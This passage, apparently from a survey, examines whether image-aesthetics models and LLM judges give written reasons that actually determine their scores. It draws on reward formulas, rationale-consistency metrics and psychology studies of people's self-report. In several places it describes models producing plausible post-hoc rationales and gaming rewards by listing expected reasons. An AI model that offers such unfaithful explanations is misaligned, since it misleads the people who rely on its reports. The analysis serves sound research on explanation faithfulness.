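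The separation also affects what the comment can explain. In the loss formula, the words of the comment follow the marker and not the number, so the model learns to write comments without the score as input. The comment can still draw on the activations that determined the score, which makes this another case of shared features, even though a reader sees a number followed by what looks like its justification. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the model gives a photograph 6.93 and then comments that the picture might be better without a tree in the centre. That may be good advice, but it doesn't explain why the score is among the higher ones in AVA.

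The training data make such mismatches likely. Ma and his co-authors kept one comment for each photograph, while the target score is the average of many people's votes. The person who disliked the tree may have voted 4. So even in the data, the comment was never the reason for the average. In the standard models, the comment and the score interfered with each other during training, but that doesn't mean the models used the comment's content to compute the score. It would therefore be wrong to say that ROC4MLLM removed an explanation that those models had.

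### Expert analyses in ArtiMuse

One way to improve the written reasons is to train the model on experts' analyses. *ArtiMuse* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name and a dataset of 10,000 images, including 4,111 photographs, 3,095 paintings and works of calligraphy, and 1,453 AI-generated images. The supplement to the 2026 conference version lists 35 annotators: 23 art professionals, eight computer vision professionals and four others. At least four annotators rated each image from 1 to 10 on seven attributes, and a fixed formula combines the ratings.

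| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overall gestalt (general appeal and impact) | 0.38 |
| Originality and creativity | 0.15 |
| Theme and communication | 0.15 |
| Emotion and viewer response | 0.10 |
| Technical execution | 0.08 |
| Composition and design | 0.07 |
| Visual elements and structure | 0.07 |

Experts also provided a written analysis of each attribute and an eighth text that assesses the image as a whole.

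These human scores are unusual because one can say exactly how each came about. Raising the rating for composition from 5 to 8 adds 0.07 × 3 = 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, and the same rise in overall gestalt adds 1.14. Overall gestalt has the most weight but explains the least, since "it has great overall appeal" nearly restates the score. It plays a role similar to the residual in Liu and Wagemans's model.

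ArtiMuse itself doesn't use the formula. It is trained in two stages, first to write analyses of pictures and then to output a single token for the overall score. Cao and colleagues chose 101 letter pairs already in the model's vocabulary as the score tokens, from "aa" for 0 to "ey" for 100. As with rating words, the final score is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. The rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.614 with letter pairs, 0.582 with 100 characters in no meaningful order, and 0.571 with five rating words. On AVA, which has far more training pictures, the choice hardly mattered (0.827, 0.826 and 0.820).

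ArtiMuse also did better than Q-Align, which reached 0.551 on the experts' images. On PARA, ArtiMuse reached 0.936 and Q-Align 0.913. A version of ArtiMuse that learned to score only from AVA's votes reached 0.395 on the experts' images, so a model that predicts amateur votes well may not predict expert judgement well. A language model that compared written analyses with an expert's text judged ArtiMuse's better than those of three other models, though this measures agreement with people, not faithfulness.

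A user asks ArtiMuse to evaluate a picture on one attribute at a time, and asks for the score in a separate request. The same network handles both, but the analyses are not part of the input when it computes the score. ArtiMuse could therefore criticise a picture on every attribute and still give it 80. Its designers could have had the model predict the seven ratings and combine them using the experts' weights. Each rating would then have contributed a known share of the score, as in a concept bottleneck, but the written analyses would still have needed a separate link to the ratings.

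### The score first, then the reasons

Most of the text from which ArtiMuse learned came about in the opposite way from a critic's judgement. Besides the experts' images, its team used 361,194 pictures from public datasets. For 351,828 of these, or 97%, they had scores but no suitable comments, according to the supplement to *ArtiMuse*. They therefore gave another multimodal model the picture and its score, told it that an expert panel had awarded the score, and asked it for a step-by-step analysis of the picture's strengths and weaknesses. The arrows then run like this:

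picture → score → text

picture → text

The text depends on the picture and the score, but the score doesn't depend on the text.

This method solves a practical problem. Cao and his co-authors found that multimodal models tend to praise pictures whatever their quality, and giving the model a low score prompts it to be more critical. But the model that wrote the analyses had no information about why people gave the scores. Most of the scores came from AVA, where the "expert panel" was in fact the users of DPChallenge. For the "Faceless" photograph, the prompt would include the score 5.46, and the model would have to find reasons for a lukewarm verdict that perhaps no voter reached.

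Some of the experts' text also came after they had finished scoring, when they discussed the images in groups and the team recorded and transcribed what they said. People can misremember or improve their reasons afterwards, but an expert who has rated a picture at least has reasons to recall, while a model given a score from elsewhere can only generate a guess at them.

An LLM judge may also give its score first, outputting "7" for an essay and then a paragraph of reasons. Language models generate text from left to right, so the reasons can't change the score. They could still be accurate, because the activations that led to the 7 remain available while the judge writes, and it could in principle learn to describe them. But training it to imitate people's explanations doesn't specifically teach it to do this, because the training compares its reasons with what people wrote and not with its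 own computation.

The number can also shape the reasons. One could test how much by replacing the 7 with a 3 and letting the judge continue. The reasons depend on the number if the "concise argument" becomes an "underdeveloped argument", and more on the essay if they stay the same. But neither result would show what produced the 7.

Reasons written after the score may still help a student improve the essay, because they can describe its merits accurately even if they did not affect the grade.

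### The reasons first, then the score

If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the score. Researchers call such a rationale a chain of thought, or chain for short. The arrows are

picture → chain → score

picture → score

The second line is there because the model still has access to the picture when it outputs the number. It might compute a score of about 3 from the pixels alone, write two sentences about blur, and output 3 regardless of what the sentences said. Putting the reasons first therefore makes it possible that they affected the score, but doesn't show that they did. Testing this requires changing the written reasons and checking whether the score changes too.

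The same arrows help explain how the order can affect accuracy. Reasons written before the score can alter it directly, for better or worse. If the score comes first, the reasons cannot alter it, but the request for them might, because it is part of the model's input. Learning to write reasons can also change the model itself, as the small losses in the standard models from Ma and his co-authors suggest.

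*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested the effect of removing written explanations from LLM judges' output. The judges wrote a detailed explanation before each verdict in the main experiment and gave only the verdict in a follow-up. On an easier set of questions, most judges, including many of the strong ones, did worse without the explanation. On a harder set, weaker judges often did much worse without it, while a few of the best were unaffected or improved slightly.

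The test measured consistency, not agreement with people. In one check, a judge scores two answers separately, then compares them directly, and passes if it prefers the one it scored higher. A judge that always prefers the longer answer could pass every time. The experiment compared giving reasons first with giving no reasons, so it doesn't show how judges perform when they give reasons after the verdict.

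### Training that rewards only the score

In *Q-Insight*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an image-quality model to write chains without giving it any examples of good reasons. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's answers a reward and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The model writes eight answers for each photograph, each with a chain and a score from 1 to 5. An answer gets one point for correct format, which includes putting the chain in the marked place, and a second point if its score is within 0.35 of the photograph's MOS.

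The program then compares the eight answers with one another. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

where rᵢ is its reward. Suppose the photograph's MOS is 3.4, all eight answers have the correct format, and two of them give scores between 3.05 and 3.75. Those two get a reward of 2 and the other six get 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is about +1.73 for the two accurate answers and −0.58 for the others. Training raises the probability of every word in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every word in an answer with a negative one.

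Training therefore rewards or penalises the chain according to the score that follows it. If one of the answers with an accurate score correctly describes compression artefacts and the other describes blur that isn't there, training reinforces both equally. An answer that describes the artefacts correctly but then gives 3.8 becomes less likely, and so does its chain. Over many photographs, training may still favour true observations if they tend to lead to more accurate scores. But this depends on the chain influencing the score, which is in doubt. Another training term penalises the model for moving too far from the original model. This helps keep the chains fluent and ordinary, which favours plausibility but doesn't check whether they are true.

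Li and colleagues also provide evidence that rewarding a model's scores doesn't ensure that it can name a picture's faults. When they trained their model only on scores, it was poor at noticing details such as JPEG compression, so they added a second task that rewards the model for correctly naming the type and severity of a picture's distortion. Training on both tasks raised the average rank correlation with human scores on seven datasets from 0.739 to 0.783, and the correlation on CSIQ, a dataset of artificially distorted pictures, from 0.640 to 0.824.

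The second task does reward true statements about pictures, but in separate exercises with different photographs, so it doesn't check the chains the model writes when it scores. Even there, the model made mistakes that would matter in an explanation. It named the right type of distortion for 92.8% of the test pictures on average, but got both type and severity right for only 48.0%. It also reported a distortion in 24% of the pictures that had none, compared with 7% for an earlier system. Li and his co-authors suggest that writing out its reasoning may make the model more sensitive to possible distortions. If the same tendency carries over to scoring, some of its chains will report distortions that don't exist.

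### Rewards for ranking pictures

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualQuality-R1*, reward the model for putting pictures in the right order. Their prompt tells the model to write its thinking first and then a score from 1 to 5, and the model produces six answers for each picture. For answer k about picture i, a program computes the probability that picture i is better than picture j,

pₖ = Φ((qₖ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² + γ))

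where qₖ is the score in that answer, μⱼ is the average of the six scores for picture j, σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the variances of the two sets of scores, and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If people rated picture i higher, the reward is √pₖ, and if they rated it lower, the reward is √(1 − pₖ). The program averages this over the other pictures in the batch.

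For example, suppose an answer gives picture i a score of 3.6, picture j averages 3.0, and the variances are 0.04 and 0.05. The difference of 0.6 is twice the square root of 0.09, so pₖ is 0.977. The reward is 0.99 if people preferred picture i and 0.15 if they preferred picture j. As in Q-Insight, the calculation doesn't use anything the model wrote before the score.

Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding half a point to every score leaves all the rewards the same. The reward therefore doesn't favor 3.0 over 3.5 for a particular picture, as long as the other pictures' scores shift by the same amount. A chain that seems to explain why a picture deserves 3.0 can at best explain why it ranks above some pictures and below others, but it usually doesn't mention any other picture.

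Wu and colleagues show how the model's written reasoning about one digitally enlarged picture changed during training. The original model's text listed clear details and vibrant colours as strengths, and the score was 4.80. After 50 steps of training, the text described the picture as somewhat abstract or stylised. By the end, it mentioned a possible filter, a surreal appearance and a lack of sharpness, and the score was 3.00. They take this as a sign that the model learned to reason more like a person and to notice subtle artefacts.

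That is possible, and it would be an impressive result for a reward that ignores the text. But a model could also learn from the pixels to give such pictures lower scores, and write more critical text because critical text usually accompanies low scores. One selected picture can't show which explanation is right. During training, the model's six scores for each picture moved closer together. If the faults cited in the six chains still differ, the particular faults can't matter much to the score.

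Both models predict human ratings well on unfamiliar kinds of picture. After training on artificially distorted pictures, VisualQuality-R1 reached an average rank correlation of 0.777 on eight other datasets, compared with 0.766 for Q-Insight and 0.632 for Q-Align, which writes no reasons. Q-Align also learned from labelled examples instead of rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that written reasoning caused the improvement. Wu and his co-authors warn that writing out the reasoning takes a lot of time and computation, and that it may compound early mistakes into confidently wrong scores.

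A model can also match this performance without writing reasons when it scores. *Reasoning as Representation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small image model to match pictures with the reasoning chains that Q-Insight had written about them. The small model then scores new pictures without writing anything. It has about 4% of Q-Insight's parameters and comparable accuracy. The chains were evidently useful for training, but this result doesn't show whether Q-Insight's own scores depend on them.

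These methods are spreading from image quality to aesthetics, which Wu and his co-authors had named as a next step. *One Model, Two Minds* (2026) proposes a single model for both, with reasoning that depends on which of the two it is assessing. Checking whether the reasons are true will be harder for aesthetics. Researchers can add noise to a picture and reward a model for reporting it, as Li and his co-authors did. But the only labels for whether a composition is balanced or a mood convincing are people's opinions, and people may disagree about those as much as about the score.

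## Agreement with human reasons, and why it is not faithfulness

There is no objective test of whether a composition is balanced, so researchers usually grade rationales about taste against human judgment. They compare the model's text with an expert's, or ask people which of two texts is better. Both methods measure plausibility, so a model can do well on them even if it computes its score from something its rationale never mentions.

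### Overlap with expert comments

*NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which models had to choose the better of two photographs and give reasons. Each pair showed the same scene photographed with different cameras. Professional imaging designers had chosen the better photograph and written down why, usually in terms of sharpness, texture, noise and how natural the picture looked. Entrants received 100 pairs for training, and the final test had 101.

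The organisers first measured how closely the wording of the model's text matched the expert's by averaging two standard measures, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. BLEU-4 counts how many of the model's sequences of one to four words also occur in the expert's text. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The overlap counted only when the model chose the right picture.

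Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two explanations give the same reason. "Image A keeps the texture of the fabric" and "the weave of the jacket is clearer on the left" share hardly any words, but they make the same point when Image A is on the left. Changing "Image A" to "Image B" in the first sentence reverses its meaning while leaving nearly all the words the same.

The organisers therefore also had a language model compare each rationale with the expert's and grade it from 0 to 1. They told it to check whether the rationale covered the same aspects, was right about them and avoided padding. The two measures can disagree sharply. On the test pairs, the model's grades averaged 0.55 for the team VCIP Pi Group and 0.45 for IH-VQA, but the word overlaps, worked out from the published totals, were about 0.10 and 0.21, which reverses their order. VCIP Pi Group had the best reasons, but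 its system picked the right photograph in 67.3% of the pairs, while the most accurate system picked it in 72.3% and scored only 0.40 for its reasons.

An LLM judge may also be more reliable for comparing models than for scoring single texts. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. The judge's average scores for the models followed the broad trend of people's ratings, but its scores on individual excerpts for faithfulness to the context and for correctness differed systematically from people's, particularly when an interpretation went beyond the literal words. The comparison is small, because people rated only 60 of the interpretations. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen out weak models, not to replace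 human judgement. If the same holds for photographs, a model's high average score is only weak evidence that the rationale a particular photographer receives matches an expert's.

### Which rationale people prefer

People can also grade rationales without an expert's text, by choosing the better of two. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied what these choices depend on. They used answers to 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and to 80 questions from the benchmark MT-Bench. Three language models rated the answers on twelve attributes, and three of the researchers rated a sample by hand. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from the ratings, and used SHAP values to measure how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

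Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors overall. Li and colleagues compiled eight lists, one for each dataset and source of ratings, and faithfulness was among the top five in only one. That result needs caution because they defined faithfulness as support from "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence", and someone who sees only the text can check it against the evidence but not against the computation. Studying the text more closely may not help much. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites research in which readers failed to identify the causal relations in how a model had generated its written reasoning.

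Plausibility may influence people's preferences even more for rationales about a photograph's mood than for explanations of maths answers, because mood has no correct result to help readers reject a bad explanation.

### Matching reasons one at a time

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter measure, Rationale Consistency, for models that choose the better of two chatbot answers. It uses a dataset in which experts compared answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 comparisons into separate points, about four per comparison, and discarded vague ones. The model being tested lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares this list with the experts' points and scores each match from 0 to 1, giving 0 if the tested model missed the point, contradicted it or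 made it only in general terms. Each of the tested model's reasons can match at most one expert point, so a single broad remark cannot be counted several times.

The measure is

RC = (1/N) Σ Sₖ/nₖ

where N is the number of comparisons, nₖ is the number of points that the experts made in comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total that any one-to-one matching gives. If the experts made four points and the best matching scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, that comparison contributes 2.5/4, or 0.625.

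In one comparison, a user had asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called "Tips". The expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the name, broke the limit and used hashtags, but also faulted B for omitting the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini also preferred B. o3 gave three of the expert's four points, including that some of A's advertisements were too long. o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised B for stating the limit in its heading and labelling its options clearly.

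This was typical of the two models. Among the 19 that Wang and his co-authors tested, o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash similarly matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but fell well short of it on reasons. Even the best models reached a Rationale Consistency of only about 0.4. These figures do not seem to depend much on the model that does the matching, since replacing it with a stronger one hardly changed them.

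The measure leaves out some of what people say. The researchers told GPT-5 to keep only criticisms, so a model gets no credit for praising a joke that the experts also enjoyed. For a second test, on creative writing, they collected 350 examples and removed those on which the annotators disagreed, which left 207. This makes the standard clearer but excludes the cases where people's reasons are most likely to differ.

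Wang and his co-authors found that the reasons o3-mini listed were not the ones people gave. This is narrower than their claim that models like o3-mini reach correct judgements for incorrect reasons. o3-mini's verdict may have depended on the missing name even though its list didn't mention it, and o3's three matching reasons may have had no effect on its verdict.

They also used the experts' reasons in training. The model's reward was the product of two scores, one for its verdict and one for its reasons. The verdict scored 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise, so a wrong verdict made the whole reward zero. The score for reasons was higher when the ones that matched the experts' came earlier in the model's list. For example, if the experts made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the fraction of reasons that match is 1 after the first reason and 2/3 after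 the third. The score is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of expert points, (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the first and second reasons matched instead, it would be 0.5.

| Training | Rationale Consistency, general test | Rationale Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

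Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons less like people's. The share that cited specific evidence fell from 93.6% to 45.4%, and such reasons gave way to remarks like "Response B is more detailed". Rewarding the reasons as well raised the share to 98.7% and improved the verdicts. The larger of two models averaged 84.6% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone. But on creative writing, the subject closest to taste, Rationale Consistency ended only 0.014 above its starting value, so most of the gain did not carry over.

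### The expert's reasons with a different computation

Suppose a program grades essays by dividing the number of words by 100, so that an essay of 620 words gets 6.2. A separate language model, trained on teachers' comments, writes "The argument is clear but the evidence is thin." The teacher wrote the same sentence and gave the essay a 6. The model's comment gets a perfect score for word overlap and for matching the teacher's reasons, and readers may like it. But the student could replace all the evidence with filler of the same length and still get 6.2. The explanation "this essay has 620 words" would be entirely faithful but would score zero for agreement with the teacher.

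The winning team in the photograph competition, IH-VQA, similarly used one set of models to choose the picture and another model to write the reasons. The first set, called the Answer Model, consists of image classifiers that output only a choice. The other, the Thinking Model, is a language model that learned to write in the experts' style and received the Answer Model's output as part of its input. According to the team's own paper, *iDiff* (2026), the Thinking Model also states its own preference after comparing details. Its text may therefore reflect how it reached that preference, but it cannot show that the classifiers relied on the same details. For example, the text might praise the weave of a jacket when the classifiers had responded to noise in the background.

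The competition's rules allowed this arrangement, and a photographer might find the text helpful. But measures of agreement could not have revealed it, because they use only the choice and the text. Every agreement score would have stayed the same if IH-VQA had replaced its classifiers with others that made the same choices on different grounds.

Wang and his co-authors also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. The resulting model did slightly better on the two benchmarks, averaging 85.5%, but its reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% when they multiplied the rewards. When the listed reasons contradict the verdict, the verdict evidently didn't follow from them. Multiplying the rewards removed most of the contradictions, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons affect the verdict.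 A model can earn the full reward by working out the winner internally and then listing an expert's likely objections to the loser.

### How well people know their own reasons

Measures of agreement treat the expert's text as the correct answer. The text may be a good account of the photograph's merits, but psychologists have found reasons to doubt that people accurately describe what led them to a verdict.

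Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

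Another of their studies resembles a deletion test. People read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown. Some copies left out one or both of two descriptive passages. This had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the scene, but most people who had read the passages said that they made it more moving. People whose copies lacked a passage made similar predictions about its effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements with common-sense theories of what usually affects them, rather than by observing their own thinking. If so, a language model could learn those theories from people's comments without learning what influences their votes.

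Critics have questioned how much these studies prove. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant experienced only one version of the situation, and so could not observe the difference the researchers found by comparing groups. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately during a task than when asked afterwards to explain what they did. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) pointed out that the shoppers may have been correct to deny that position mattered. Someone who examines the stockings from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good will tend to choose a pair on the right, even though each decision is based on quality.

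Giving reasons may also change the judgement. For *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked these jams between 1st and 44th out of 45. Some students listed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others did an unrelated task. The ratings of the students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggest that thinking about reasons draws attention to qualities that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to the person.

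The lower correlation suggests that the second group judged differently, but it does not prove that they judged worse, because students need not like the jams that experts like. Later work indicates that the effect depends on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating quantities.

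If the effect extends to photographs, raters who must justify their scores may give different scores from raters who only vote. Photographs on DPChallenge get far more votes than comments, so commenters may have thought about the picture differently from the typical voter.

People can even give reasons for a choice they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The explanations for swapped faces were about as detailed and confident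 as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues found the same effect in a supermarket in 2010, when shoppers noticed no more than about a third of the swaps between jams or teas they had just compared. But when Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, some participants described in detail how they had made the choice, guided by an interviewer, and they noticed 80% of the swaps. The experiments don't show how often people's explanations of their real choices are wrong, since someone who had good reasons for choosing one face might invent reasons only when handed the other.

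A professional who assesses noise and sharpness every day, and describes them while looking at the picture, is in a better position to explain a judgment than a shopper asked about stockings, so these studies do not show that experts' comments are worthless. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) nevertheless applies the psychologists' caution to language models. It credits them with producing good rationales but not with identifying the source of a decision. Even a perfect account of how an expert reached a verdict would not describe how the model computed its score.

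### Why a list of features may not settle a verdict

A philosophical argument suggests that an expert's stated reasons would be incomplete even if they were perfectly sincere and accurate. Frank Sibley made it in his essay *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). He distinguished aesthetic qualities, such as delicacy and garishness, from non-aesthetic features, such as pale colours and thin, curving lines. The argument runs roughly as follows:

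1. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a picture has pale colours and thin lines, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate.
2. The picture is delicate because of features like its colours and lines, and a small change to them can destroy the delicacy.
3. For any list of such features that someone offers as enough for delicacy, there could be a picture that has every feature on the list and is not delicate.
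4. If a list could guarantee delicacy, someone without taste could apply the word correctly just by checking the list.

So no list of non-aesthetic features guarantees an aesthetic quality, and people have to look at the picture to judge.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about lists. Sibley supported it by pointing out that the features typical of delicate pictures, such as pale colours and thin lines, are also typical of insipid ones. He accepted that such features count towards delicacy, but argued that no combination of them guarantees it. He also accepted that some features rule a quality out. For example, a picture done entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish.

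Other philosophers have challenged different steps of the argument. Ted Cohen doubted in 1973 that anyone can separate words that require taste from words that do not. Peter Kivy argued that some aesthetic words, such as "unified", do have sufficient conditions. A piece of music in which one theme returns throughout might count as unified for that reason alone, and a listener could confirm this without much taste.

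If a picture's aesthetic qualities depend on its non-aesthetic features, two pictures with exactly the same pixels, shown in the same way, should have the same qualities. The full list of pixel values would then determine those qualities, even if nobody could infer them from the list, and a model that scores photographs may learn a rule that predicts people's verdicts from those values. Sibley could accept this, since he was writing about what people can infer from descriptions they understand. His argument counts against the idea that a short written rationale could contain everything that determines the score, but it does not show that a model cannot score photographs well.

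The accuracy with which AADB's attribute ratings predict its overall scores is not good evidence against Sibley, because most of those attributes are not the kind of feature he meant. A rater who marks the light as helping the picture has already used taste to judge it. A correlation between attributes and scores also doesn't show that the attributes guarantee the scores.

Two photographs could therefore share every feature that an expert's rationale mentions and still deserve different scores. A model that reproduces the list "pale colours, thin lines, empty background" has matched the expert's reasons, but the list doesn't show whether the photograph should score 8 for being delicate or 4 for being insipid.

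### An audit of tutors' reasons

*Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) tried to test whether people's stated reasons account for their grades. It describes a dataset in which ten tutors produced 400 gradings of 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors marked each story on ten criteria, such as plot, characters and accuracy, for a total out of 40, and highlighted passages as evidence for each criterion. The paper reports that removing criteria changed a reconstructed score substantially, while removing passages hardly changed it, and suggests that the passages may mainly serve as justification after the fact.

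This difference follows from the way they calculate the reconstructed score. Each criterion r first receives a value between 0 and 1,

pᵣ = (1/n) Σ marksᵣ / maxᵣ

where n is the number of passages the tutor highlighted for that criterion, and the sum runs over those passages. Nothing inside the sum depends on the passage. If a tutor gives 3 marks out of 6 for characters and highlights four passages, each passage has the value 0.5 and so does their average. Removing one passage leaves three values of 0.5, and the average is still 0.5. It stays there whichever passages one removes, until the last one goes. The value then drops to 0, because the researchers define it as 0 when there are no passages.

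The reconstructed score is a weighted sum,

EFS = 40 × Σ wᵣpᵣ

where wᵣ is the weight of criterion r, and the weights add up to 1. If characters has a weight of 0.2, it contributes 40 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4 points. With the weights held fixed, removing the criterion takes away all 4 points, and removing three of its four passages takes away none. Removing all four passages also takes away 4 points, exactly as much as removing the criterion. The formula would give these results even if the tutors had highlighted passages at random, and also if one particular passage had decided the grade.

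The weights do not come from the tutors' reasoning either. Talsania and her co-authors calculate them from how much a criterion's value varies between essays and whether it falls to zero when its evidence is removed. They then compare three criteria that had large effects when removed (description, theme depth and characters) with three that had small effects (opening, ending and plot). Removing a criterion from the first group lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average, and removing one from the second lowered it by less than 1%. But they had chosen the groups based on results from the same kind of removal, so a large difference was to be expected. The paper gives no comparable figures for removing passages.

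The numbers are also inconsistent. In the analysis of how grades vary, the degrees of freedom correspond to 50 essays and 183 gradings, not 100 and 400. That analysis attributes about 6.8% of the variation in grades to differences between tutors, which suggests that some were stricter than others but isn't evidence of whether they reported their reasons accurately.

The numbers of passages that tutors highlighted for the ten criteria predicted only 16% of the variation in total grades, a result that does not depend on the formula for the reconstructed score. One tutor highlighted four passages about characters in an essay and gave a third of the marks for them, but highlighted a single passage about theme in another essay and gave full marks. The number of passages is therefore a poor guide to the grade, and would be even if every passage mattered, because tutors can highlight faults as well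 as merits.

Talsania and her co-authors acknowledge that their results do not show what caused the tutors' grades, because they kept those grades fixed. Finding the cause would require changing the essays and having them graded again. Tutors could grade some versions with the highlighted passages rewritten and others with different passages of similar length rewritten. If the highlighted passages had influenced the grades, rewriting them should change the grades more. A tutor who remembers the original essay might repeat the old grade, so different tutors would have to grade the different versions, and differences in their strictness would make the comparison less precise.

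## Testing whether the score depends on the written reasons

To test whether a model's score depends on its written reasons, a program can replace the reasons, leave everything else unchanged, and record the new score. Suppose a model receives a photograph, writes reasons that mention a tilted horizon, and outputs 5.9. A researcher can delete the remark about the horizon, or substitute reasons written about someone else's photograph, and check whether the score is still 5.9. Finding out what caused a tutor's grade is much harder, because someone would have to rewrite the essay and find another tutor to mark it.

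When the chain comes first, the picture can affect the score through it (image → chain → score, the mediated path) or without it (image → score, the direct path). Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, write the probability of a chain c and a score s for an image x as

π(c, s | x) = π(c | x) π(s | x, c)

The first factor describes how the model writes the chain c. The second contains both the picture x and the chain c, so the score may depend on either or both. Their experiments hold x fixed and change c.

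### Sufficiency and necessity

A chain of written reasons is sufficient if it alone is enough to work out the score, and necessary if removing or altering it changes the score. A chain that lists heavy blur, dull colours and a bad crop may be sufficient for a 2 but not necessary, since the model might have output 2 without writing anything. A chain can also be necessary but not sufficient. For example, the phrase "something is off here" might lower the score whenever it occurs, although nobody could work out the score from it.

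Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure both properties on text problems with exact answers. For sufficiency, they delete the answer from the chain and have a second model solve the problem twice, once from the question and the chain and once from the chain alone. The chain passes if the two answers agree. For necessity, they cut the chain off after k tokens (words or word fragments) and make the original model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability of its eventual answer at that point, and p_T the probability after the whole chain of T tokens, the measure is

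CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A model that gives its final answer a probability of 0.95 from the first word of its reasoning chain to the last has a CIR of zero, however long the chain is.

Deleting the answer from the chain of reasoning first is essential, because a chain that ends "so this deserves 3.6" is trivially sufficient for a score of 3.6. Yu and her co-authors delete exact matches, but that isn't enough for ratings, because a word such as "fair" can convey nearly the same number as the deleted score.

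### Attention to the chain

Zhao and colleagues, who trained a small image model on Q-Insight's written reasoning, argue that Q-Insight's own scores depend mainly on that reasoning. They measured how Q-Insight divided its attention between the picture and the reasoning when it output its score, leaving out the fixed prompt. The reasoning received 95% and the picture 5%. They think this explains why Q-Insight does well on unfamiliar kinds of picture. The reasoning takes up fewer than 100 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for a picture of 512 by 384 pixels, and a more compact representation should pick up fewer quirks of one dataset.

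Attention shows where the model collects information for the score, but it is poor evidence that the score depends on the words. What attention passes on is a weighted sum,

Σ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is the list of numbers that the token supplies. A small weight on large numbers can matter more than a large weight on small ones. If the chain has a total weight of 0.95 and its lists have length 1, it contributes at most 0.95. If the image has a weight of 0.05 and its lists have length 40, it can contribute 2.

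The chain's tokens can also carry information about the picture that isn't in the words. The picture comes before the chain in the model's input, so while the model processes the word "the" in the chain, earlier layers can copy information from the picture to that position. By attending to "the", the model may then be using the picture indirectly. Even if the score depends on the words, equal attention to "sharp" and "blurred" would not show whether swapping them changes the score.

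Li and Nishida (2026), in *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about closely related models. ("Blind" means the model has no undistorted original for comparison.) One of their models was a reproduction of Q-Insight trained only to score. When the picture was available, they reported normalised attention weights of around 0.06 for the tokens outside the image, whose contribution they called negligible because the raw attention values for the image were far larger. The two groups may have averaged over different layers or grouped the tokens differently. The dispute is hard to settle with more attention measurements, and removing the picture or the chain is a more direct test.

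### Scores from the text alone

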